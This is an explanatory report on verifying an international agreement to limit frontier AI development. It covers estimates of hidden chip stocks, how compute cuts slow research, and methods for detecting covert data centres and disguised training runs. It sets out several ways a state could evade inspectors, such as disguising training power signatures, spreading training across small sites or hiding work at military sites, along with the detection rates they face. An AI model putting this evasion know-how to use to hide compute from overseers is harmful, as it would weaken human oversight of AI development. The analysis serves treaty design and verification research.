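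Scher and colleagues drafted their proposed agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of them guesses that inspectors under the agreement would miss the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips, but adds that nobody knows. Some would be chips that owners hid in advance, and others might be large numbers of ordinary gaming chips adapted for AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from records of production and ownership. They report that Epoch AI could name the companies that own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

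Koopmanschap and Barten give their figure of one million in chips, but the unit is very probably H100-equivalents, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. About 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could supply one million H100-equivalents.

A million chips is also a weak upper limit. Investigators who know a chip's owner don't necessarily know where it is, and a government could requisition chips from a company with perfect records. The total number of chips also keeps growing. If it rose from 20.2 million to 200 million, the same 5 percent share would be 10 million, although an official chip registry ought to reduce the share. A single project would probably have fewer, because the untraced chips presumably belong to many buyers and are unlikely to be in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a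 deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they consider the larger size difficult to hide.

| What the figure covers | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that inspectors miss under a worldwide halt | 10,000–500,000 | One researcher's guess |
| Chips China could divert before a deal | 200,000–2.8 million | 80% interval, if the world has 200 million |
| Hidden stock in the scenario | 500,000 | Assumption in one branch |
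| Chips with no traceable owner | About 1 million | Production and ownership records |
| Chips already smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million | 90% interval |

The figures overlap, but they measure different things. The smuggled chips, for instance, belong to many firms that have little reason to hide them from their own government. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips was about 3 percent of the world's compute, more than twice the top of the range for diversion before a deal. That range assumes much better enforcement than the United States has achieved so far. The first four rows all come from people who work for groups that want international limits on AI, which might incline them to think the hidden share is manageable.

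Any of these stocks would be enough to break the proposed rules. Even 10,000 H100s could exceed the lowest proposed ban limit within days, and 500,000 working as one cluster would exceed the highest, 10^27 FLOP, in about two months. A developer can spread training over many small sites at extra cost, though *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that suitable sites are limited. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible, but it would be so slow and expensive that only an operator who cared about concealment above all else would choose it.

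A private group would find it much harder to collect chips on this scale. A reader of MIRI's proposal objected that a Latin American drug cartel could do it, because it has plenty of money, a ban would leave many useless chips for sale, and some researchers would defect. A MIRI researcher replied that owners could still run existing models on monitored chips, so the chips would keep their value and few would be available. Governments would also try to keep chips and recruits from the cartels, and few people know how to build a frontier model. The reply is fairly persuasive about frontier training, but it barely covers smaller models.

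### Why fewer chips mean slower research

A project with a tenth of the chips may take less than ten times as long. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would go six times slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Research compute includes the chips used to run experiments, run AI researchers and train the final model.

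Two effects produce the figure of six. A smaller project can run fewer experiments, so it discovers better methods more slowly. The team used interviews and surveys to estimate that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Cutting that compute tenfold should therefore make discovery about 2.5 times slower at first.

The smaller project also has to discover more. Its training runs are a tenth of the size, so it needs better methods than the leading company had in order to reach the same capability. The easiest improvements come first, and each later one takes more work. This pushes the total slowdown above 2.5, though it can't exceed the full factor of ten. In simplified notation, the slowdown *N* is:

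*N* = *c*^((*a* + *b*) / (1 + *b*))

Here *c* is the factor by which compute falls, *a* is how strongly research depends on compute, and *b* is how quickly new improvements become harder to find. With *a* at 0.4, which corresponds to the survey result, a tenfold cut in compute makes research 2.5 times slower if *b* is zero, and the slowdown approaches ten if *b* is very large. Setting *b* at about 1.7 gives a slowdown of six. The team is most uncertain about how fast methods are improving today, which it says accounts for most of the width of its interval.

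The formula is a power law, so it is easy to extend to larger cuts. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. A hidden project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else combined. The table shows the results of extending the formula to projects of several sizes. The AI Futures Project has not published these figures, which are extrapolated far beyond the tenfold cut it studied.

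| Hidden H100-equivalents | Research compute compared with 100 million | Slowdown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 33 times less | 15 times | 7–24 |
| 1.5 million | 67 times less | 26 times | 10–44 |
| 500,000 | 200 times less | 60 times | 18–120 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 times less | 220 times | 43–510 |

If the rest of the world could get from AI that automates programming to superintelligence in one year, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about 60 years (range 18 to 120). Under the same assumption, a project with 3 million, or 1.5 percent of the world's compute, would take about 15 years. That is close to Alexander's estimate of "north of a decade", though the match may be partly luck.

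Comparing the hidden project with the whole world overstates how much the agreement slows it, because no single company has 100 million chips. The project with 500,000 chips has 40 times less compute than a leading company with 20 million, and would be about 18 times slower. The slowdown could also be larger than the team's model estimates. The model treats progress as one continuous training run, but a real developer sometimes has to start a new model from scratch, which takes a small project especially long. Some experiments may also be impossible below a certain size, in which case the power law would no longer hold.

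The calculation's largest omission is outside help, such as stolen weights or algorithms that leak from lawful laboratories. It assumes that a hidden project makes all its own discoveries and starts with the same models as everyone else.

### When other people's discoveries leak

The AI Futures Project expects methods to reach hidden projects but chips to stay where inspectors can count them. This is the main reason governments in its scenario restrain algorithmic research but let the lawful stock of chips grow enormously. A hidden project can copy a new method that improves lawful models, but it gains little when those models improve because companies use more chips.

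How much research would leak to covert projects depends on how open it is. One author estimates that covert projects could use about 38 percent of total progress if companies had to publish nearly all their training code and methods, and about 7 percent if researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation. Openness is the preferred option in the scenario because outside experts could check whether new models were safe, and companies would have less to gain from a secret breakthrough. The percentages are personal estimates, but they illustrate a conflict, since a government can't let every independent expert examine a training method and also keep it from a foreign intelligence service.

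The same author estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a covert project will overtake the lawful ones, or will be on course to do so and force them to respond. That estimate would be far too high if a hidden project always needed 60 years to do one year's work, so the author evidently takes leaks, theft and errors in the model seriously. A colleague estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the agreement would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years. After a collapse, governments could go back to racing openly.

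### How better methods shrink the task

Leaked research helps a hidden project most when the project has a fixed target, such as the ability to design a biological weapon. The number of chips needed to reach such a target falls quickly at the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett collects, which range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how many chips a model that needs 100,000 today would need later, if the time allowed for training stays the same. The middle column uses an illustrative rate within Barnett's range.

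| Years from now | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 | Less than 1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 10 | Less than 1 |

Even at the low rate, a government that could reliably find only clusters of 10,000 or more chips could no longer stop the training after a little over two years. After about eight years at the low rate, or slightly more than two at the high rate, the training would fit on the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would let private owners keep unmonitored.

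The last entries in the right-hand column should not be taken literally. Researchers measured these rates over a few years when the field was growing fast, publishing heavily and getting more chips every year. Training methods can't improve forever, and a model still has to fit in a computer's memory. But even the low rate is a serious problem for any agreement meant to last a decade.

This also explains why the 60-fold slowdown is so sensitive to leaks. If outside research continued at the low rate and all of it reached the hidden project, 500,000 chips would do the work of 100 million in less than five years. At the high rate, it would take about 16 months. The hidden project would still be behind lawful companies if they were free to use the same methods on far more chips, but that might not stop it from developing a particular capability that people fear.

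MIRI notes that hidden chips wear out, although its researcher knew of no good estimate of how fast. If a tenth of them fail each year and the owner can't replace any, a stock of 500,000 falls to about 330,000 in four years. Over the same period, the low rate of algorithmic progress makes each surviving chip 81 times as useful for reaching a fixed target, so the project's effective capacity still grows more than fiftyfold.

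Barnett describes two ways this erodes a compute limit. If a company can train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre without exceeding the permitted total, regulators have to lower the total. If a group can train one on a cluster below the size that inspectors monitor, inspectors have to start monitoring smaller clusters.

Besides improving training, developers can get more from a chip by running a model for longer, which improves some models' answers. Barnett argues that governments might have to monitor inference as well as training if longer running times could make a permitted model dangerous. This would be less of a problem if the extra computation needed so many chips that only large, already monitored sites could do it.

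Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments can confiscate chips and close factories, but they can't make researchers forget a method or recall the thousands of copies of a published paper. Limits on research would therefore do the most good early, when governments have the least evidence that the limits are necessary.

### Could governments slow the research itself?

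Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Supporters have not yet worked out the details. MIRI's researcher admits that the institute has not precisely defined the research it would restrict or settled on a way to check compliance. One idea is to place auditors inside the companies that used to do the research, as every American nuclear power station has two resident government inspectors.

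Such a system might not need to watch many people. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate.

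That would make a large difference. At a third of the low rate, the compute needed for a fixed target would fall by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3. A task that needed 100,000 chips at the start would take twelve years, instead of four, to shrink to 1,200. At a third of the high rate, however, the factor would still be almost 4 a year, and the task would fit on 16 chips in a little over six years. The guess about 500 people also depends on nobody taking their place. Over several years, younger researchers might learn to do the same work, particularly in a country that wanted them to.

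Barnett notes that some of these researchers might emigrate to countries where inspectors could not interview them. A government might also refuse to let inspectors into its classified research programmes. The other side then couldn't check for forbidden work, which would undermine confidence in the agreement even if none were going on.

Limits on chips would slow some research too, because scientists need computing power to test their ideas. But an early study cited by MIRI found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds of the innovations also required less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments. The proposed limits would therefore have blocked only about a third of them.

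The number of innovations may be a poor measure of how much they contribute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario says that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both figures could be right if researchers make many small improvements on a few chips, but most of the gain comes from a few methods that only help in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies whether the biggest advances depend on scale as a central question in the debate over how quickly AI could improve itself. If the most important advances take a lot of compute to test, a small project will struggle to find them alone, though it could still copy them once somebody else had tested them.

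MIRI proposes a list of approved techniques, which would make testing harder. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips would have to show inspectors the code, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. A hidden project could then use monitored chips only for small experiments, but it could still run larger ones on its own hidden chips. The list would therefore restrain a licensed company more than it would a state with 500,000 chips in a secret building.

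AI that automates research would weaken these controls. Interviews and auditors monitor human researchers, and Barnett expects them to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. A secret project would need fewer scientists, and a model that can do research may need only a few chips to run. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent anyone from training such models, even if the models can't do much direct harm.

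Chips would still impose some limit. In the AI Futures Project's model, even an unlimited supply of AI programmers makes research at most about 15 times as productive, because each idea still has to be tested by experiment, so a hidden project could have more AI researchers than it could use and spend most of its time waiting for results. The limit would be less strict if AI systems became much better than people at choosing which experiments to run. Even then, automation would help a project more if it were short of people than if it were short of chips.

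### Critics of the scenario

Some readers of *AI 2040* think it focuses too much on data centres. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Counting chips would then achieve very little. The critic wants governments to restrict what researchers may publish or teach about AI, as the United States has done with military radar since the Second World War, and would prefer to dissolve the laboratories.

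The authors reply that the plan already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. They concede that stricter limits on what researchers may tell each other would have some benefits, and are open to them if there is political will. But they worry that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, and they also see restricting speech as a concern in itself.

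Another participant objected to secrecy on different grounds. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. The critic accepted that this would be very dangerous, but thought it better than letting everyone have the algorithm. On that view, secrecy mainly gains time.

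Another objection is that a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be all the hardware a covert project needs for superintelligence, if it knew the right algorithm. A commenter calculated that such a stock can perform as many operations per second as between 1.5 million and 6 million human brains, assuming a brain needs about 10^15 operations a second. The reply was that this favours the plan's approach, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

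The reply explains why the plan restrains algorithms, but the danger remains. Nobody knows how efficient an AI algorithm can become, and the comparison with the brain is very rough. If the critic is right that a few chips could be enough, a hidden stock of 10,000 chips would be almost as worrying as one of a million, and the number of chips lawful companies had would make little difference.

### Would it be safer to stop making chips?

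Tom Davidson, who has written about the speed of AI progress, criticises the plan for accumulating "dry tinder". During the agreement, companies would build huge numbers of chips that the rules barred from the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly switch those chips to an arms race, which would then go faster than if nobody had signed. The scenario tries to limit this danger by putting new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, an arrangement few governments would find attractive. Each country could destroy its own chips as it withdrew, and neither could easily defend its chips against the other.

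The alternative is to limit the number of chips. One participant in the discussion prefers a version of the plan that lets algorithmic research continue but severely restricts the supply of compute, and thinks that in many futures this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. A more drastic option, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, would halt all frontier progress for at least several years. Governments willing to do that might also dismantle the factories that make AI chips. The AI Futures Project recommends a different plan but considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better.

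The time gained depends heavily on when the growth stops. A member of the team tested this with the group's forecasting model, in which AI would normally automate programming in 2030. Stopping growth in research and training compute at the start of 2027 made the wait for that milestone about four times as long. Stopping it two years later less than doubled the wait, because most of the necessary chips and research already existed. The pattern matters more here than the forecast date, and it implies that halting chip growth would be much less useful if governments waited until the danger was obvious.

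Halting chip production would leave the hidden project with fewer chips to steal. If production had stopped when the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the AI Futures Project's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of that stock would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly, because researchers everywhere would have less compute for experiments.

But the same number of hidden chips would be a larger share of the total. A government hiding 500,000 chips would have 2.5 percent of a world stock of 20 million, compared with 0.25 percent of a stock of 200 million. One author worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under the main plan but might gain a great deal if the world had dismantled its chip industry. Lawful companies would then have far fewer chips with which to respond.

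Which plan is safer therefore depends partly on what people fear from a hidden project. Those who mainly fear that a rival will gain a military lead have a reason to let inspected companies keep growing, so that the hidden project falls further behind. But if someone thinks a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, they care about how many chips the project has rather than its share of all chips, and have more reason to stop the companies' growth.

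## Could governments find a hidden AI project?

Estimates of how many chips a government could hide depend on how well other governments can search. A large site is fairly easy to find because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling, but a small one looks like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: controlling new chips, monitoring declared data centres and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as compute limits get stricter.

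| Method | What it picks up | Whose help it needs | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment and construction | Nobody's | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Power companies | Ambiguous at 10,000 H100-equivalents, little use at 100 |
| Chip records | Sales, shipments and owners | Chip makers, sellers and buyers | No fixed size, but smuggled chips drop out |
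| Financial intelligence | Payments for chips, buildings and power | Banks and auditors | When the sums look like ordinary business spending |
| Inspections | The chips and their work | The host government | No minimum size, but inspectors need an address |
| Intelligence agencies | Informants and intercepted messages | Informants, but not the host government | When few people know |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders have seen | Staff who can speak safely | When few people know or dare to talk |

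### Satellites and the 10-megawatt line

Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its cooling equipment is the best clue to its purpose. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket.

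Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Their conclusion relies heavily on one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Four sites are a tiny sample. A program that found half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. None was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that outsiders don't know about.

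Deliberate concealment makes a site harder to detect, so a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace, and states are the most likely owners of large hidden sites.

The research group Epoch AI has used news reports, building permits and satellite images to identify sites that hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Its analysts looked only for the largest sites, so this figure doesn't measure how much a full search would find. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 of these large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show which company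 is using the chips, let alone whether they are training a model.

### Electricity records and false leads

An AI cluster can draw nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at some times of day than at others. Power companies can look for that pattern in their billing records. Chinese officials found some hidden bitcoin miners by looking for unusual power use, but they could order the power companies to help, while a foreign government would have to ask for that help.

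At 10 megawatts, round-the-clock power use narrows the search but does not identify a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably too low. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137 in the United States alone.

By the same estimate, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Testing all of them with a method that has a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce 100 to 300 false leads, even if nobody were cheating. If five of the sites were secretly training AI and the method caught four, only 1 to 4 percent of the leads would be genuine.

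Inspectors could visit 300 sites, although the owners might object. They could not visit every business with a similar electricity bill, because the United States has millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A screening method that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce 10,000 false leads per million customers.

### Following the chips and the money

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over "hoping to detect secret data centers". Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors can count the chips where they are made. Splitting a project among many buildings later doesn't make its chips harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that controls on new chips should work for clusters of almost any size, at least while nobody can build an advanced chip factory in secret. If those controls held,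 governments would need only one thorough search, for the chips that owners failed to declare when the agreement began.

Governments can start with sales records, but these identify a chip's buyer more reliably than its present location. Nvidia knew its direct customers, but smugglers still moved hundreds of thousands of chips to China. American investigators have responded by hiding tracking devices in some shipments, including servers from Dell and Super Micro, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). They used the devices only in selected shipments already under investigation, so trackers can help confirm a suspicion that investigators already have.

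Buying 10,000 H100s costs more than $300 million, which is hard to pay without leaving a financial trail. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests adapting the methods banks and police use against money laundering to look for undeclared data centres. The post describes how the writer's acquaintances in Ukraine connected an AI tool to the government's procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. C4ADS found restricted chips in Chinese procurement records in a similar way.

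A hundred chips cost about $3 million, an ordinary purchase for a medium-sized company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats financial audits as a supplement to other methods because a cheating organisation can forge its accounts. It adds that forgery is riskier if employees can report it.

### Inspectors, spies and insiders

An inspector on site can spot even a very small cluster. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could begin inspections immediately with existing technology, by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to check that none leave. A treaty could also provide for challenge inspections, in which one country demands access to a site it finds suspicious. Nuclear inspectors check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for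 data centres.

Intelligence agencies can tell inspectors where to look. Baker, in his earlier study of nuclear arms control, argues that the agencies are better placed than inspectors to find undeclared sites because they have much more experience of spying, intercepting signals and monitoring supply chains. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and spread huge amounts of disinformation. It concludes that human sources will become more important, although AI may help a hostile security service predict where foreign officers will operate.

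Some insiders may come forward on their own. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on the published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Construction workers, suppliers and accountants might also know about a secret project.

The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends on how many people know about it and how willing they are to talk. Suppose 300 people know, and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 26 percent. If only 30 people know, the chance is 3 percent.

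The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests it could be much too high for some countries. One senior insider defected to the West after roughly half a million person-years of work. At that rate, 300 people would keep a secret for more than 1,500 years on average. That estimate is too pessimistic about detecting a hidden AI project, because most of the Soviet staff did not know the whole plan.

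To make it easier for employees to talk to inspectors, Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control. Their employer then could not tell which of them had reported something. A small, loyal team might still say nothing.

### How long could a project survive?

If all these methods together give a 15 percent chance of discovering a project each year, the project has a 44 percent chance (0.85^5) of staying hidden for five years. If the yearly chance of discovery is 30 percent, that falls to 17 percent.

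A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs only nine or ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Even if the risk of being found is 30 percent a year, the developer has about a three-in-four chance of finishing the run first. But the developer also needs time to collect the chips, which gives investigators longer to find the project.

Nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. An AI agreement could reach a 90 percent chance of detecting a hidden project over five years with a yearly detection chance of 37 percent. To reach 90 percent within a ten-month training run, the yearly chance would have to be about 94 percent.

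These calculations assume the risk of detection is the same every year, but it is probably highest while the developer is buying chips and building the site. A project that has survived two years may therefore be less likely to be found than the formula implies.

### Why independent methods matter

A second detection method helps only if it finds sites that the first one misses. If two methods each find 80 percent of hidden sites and fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 4 percent. If they always miss the same sites, together they still miss 20 percent.

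Satellites and aircraft are likely to miss many of the same sites, because both look at the outside of a building. Satellite images and electricity records make a better pair because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, a site that looks normal from above may still use an abnormal amount of power.

Using independent methods also reduces the number of false leads. In the example with 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, suppose investigators visit only the sites that a second, equally accurate test also flags. The number of false leads falls from between 100 and 300 to between one and three, and at least half of the remaining leads should be genuine. But the investigators can then expect to find about three of the five secret projects instead of four.

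A hostile government can block several otherwise independent detection methods at once, because electricity records, bank records and inspections all require its consent. Other countries would then have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and whatever records foreign suppliers had kept.

### Secret training inside a declared data centre

A licensed company doesn't need a hidden building if it can run forbidden work on chips inspectors already know about. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work at known sites as a separate problem from undeclared sites. They argue that an agreement is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors caught 95 percent of secret training in declared data centres but found only 40 percent of hidden data centres, a rational cheat would build a hidden data centre.

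Inspectors can check a known site by accounting for all of its computing time. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They then work out how much chip time the declared jobs do not account for. The site passes if that is too little for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors could also measure the site's electricity use. Training usually alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and communication among the chips, so its power use has a regular rhythm. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs using five-minute readings from a meter outside the operator's control, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a data centre doing no training would set off about three false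 alarms a day if inspectors treated every five-minute reading as a separate test.

Longer observation works better. Over a day, the method caught at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, or about one false alarm a day for every 1,000 compliant sites. In small experiments, disguised runs also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power readings instead of measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm.

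In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a program that recognises AI training from readings taken from the chips themselves, such as temperature, power and memory use. It was 98.2 percent accurate across about 1,400 real runs, with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised work of a kind new to the program. The tests used at most eight chips at once, and the results assume that the operator can't tamper with the readings.

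Inspectors could also estimate how much computing took place, whatever its purpose. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much secret computation could take place at a given power reading. This limit would help inspectors decide whether any unexplained computing was large enough to matter.

A developer might also rent chips from several cloud companies and give each only part of the job. Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that the companies could probably detect this. Rahman and Tajdari caution that each company would first have to recognise training on its own machines.

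### What if the site belongs to the military?

A military data centre is about as easy to photograph as a civilian one, but the government can admit that the building contains AI chips and still refuse to let anyone check what the chips are being used for. It may have a legitimate reason to refuse, since the same chips could be analysing intelligence or planning supplies.

Governments already buy AI chips in secret. The US government approved a classified $9 billion package to help agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency obtain advanced chips and infrastructure, according to a summary of news reports, OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). The full amount would buy nearly 300,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Such purchases are legal today, but foreign inspectors would find it very hard to tell them apart from preparations for a forbidden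 project.

Inspectors could check a site without seeing everything in it. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers that could test a secret model or program and report only whether it complied with the rules. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker. But most of the technology for confidential AI inspections is unfinished, and militaries have good reason to distrust foreign devices connected to their computers.

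A treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as nuclear agreements sometimes do. That would discourage governments from using secrecy as an excuse, though honest governments might hesitate to sign. If negotiators exempted military sites instead, a state that wanted to cheat could hide its project at one of them.

### Optimists and sceptics

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They think governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, monitors of the data passing between them, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Once fully developed, each layer could verify an agreement on its own. They treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. For now, they expect that cheats could also evade the technical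 layers, so verifying a treaty signed soon would depend mainly on people.

Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the same methods. They think verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments allow inspectors a great deal of access. But most of the technical tools need years of research, and identifying what a chip is doing is much harder when a well-funded state is trying to mislead the inspectors. They also worry that several data centres with around 5,000 chips each could work together on one model, in which case finding only the largest sites would not be enough.

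MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an even more scattered project. MIRI acknowledges that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues made it too easy to keep small groups of chips below the registration limit, and proposes a stricter definition. Under that definition, a network capable of frontier training would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit every one. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret.

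The number of sites is a persuasive reason to expect mistakes. MIRI's conclusion also assumes that governments would locate a very large share of existing chips at the start and that insiders could report what they knew. MIRI is right that nobody could guarantee every technician's silence, but that doesn't mean one of them would talk. The figures come from a simulation that extends published experiments to networks much larger than anyone has tried.

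Much of the disagreement arises because each group has a different size of project in mind. Baker and colleagues are trying to detect thousands of chips working for months, while MIRI wants to control clusters of more than 16 chips. A treaty with a limit near 10,000 chips could rely on satellites for much of the initial search. Under a limit of 16, governments would depend almost entirely on chip records and on people willing to talk.

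## What do enforcement tools achieve, and at what cost?

Finding a hidden AI project does little good unless somebody can stop it. Governments can also act earlier, by controlling who buys or rents chips. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from American controls on chip exports, since no government has tried to enforce a limit on training.

### What is already law?

| Tool | Status, December 2026 | Who bears most of the cost |
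|---|---|---|
| Export licences for advanced chips | In force in the United States | Chip makers and foreign buyers |
| Official chip registry | Proposed | Chip makers and owners |
| Location verification | Nvidia is introducing it for some customers; a legal duty awaits final votes in Congress | Chip makers and data centres |
| Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | In force since November 2026 | Data centres outside China and their customers |
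| General identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Ordered in the United States in 2023, revoked in 2025 | Cloud companies |
| Licences to train frontier models | Proposed | Developers |
| Fines, prison and seizure for illegal exports | In force | Offenders and taxpayers |
| Rewards for reporting chip smuggling | Proposed in a 2025 Senate bill | Offenders, through their fines |
| Deadline for allies to match controls on chip-making machines | Awaits final votes in Congress | Dutch and Japanese manufacturers |
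| Sabotage or attack | No agreed legal basis | Potentially everyone |

The Chip Security Act, which would make exporters keep track of advanced chips sold abroad, was not law as of 9 December 2026. A House committee passed a version in March. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The negotiated text, published on 8 December, contains all three, but both chambers still had to vote on it, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures will probably become law soon.

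The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority to restrict chip rentals. It was still a bill in April 2026, when the House Select Committee on the CCP urged Congress to pass it, and there is no sign that it has since become law. It isn't one of the three measures in the defence bill. It is probably mistaken for one because the Commerce Department restricted remote access by regulation in November and the AI Overwatch Act also addresses the subject.

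### Controlling who gets the chips

An export licence lets officials check a buyer before the chips leave, but it works only if the buyer tells the truth. Sometimes the seller notices a lie, as in an alleged attempt to buy 750 servers for $170 million through a false customer in Thailand, which failed because of one company's compliance checks (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*).

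Manufacturers can also be deceived. The House committee describes how the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC made nearly three million components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that passed them to Huawei. The United States had barred Huawei from such supplies since 2020. Although TSMC knew how many components it had made, it did not know who would use them.

A chip registry would give each chip an identity number and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such tools by how close they are to use, and concludes that a registry needs engineering work but no new science. Fewer than two dozen factories could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, which would make registration easier. But the registry would contain only what owners declared, so inspectors would still need a way to check that the chips were where the owners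 said.

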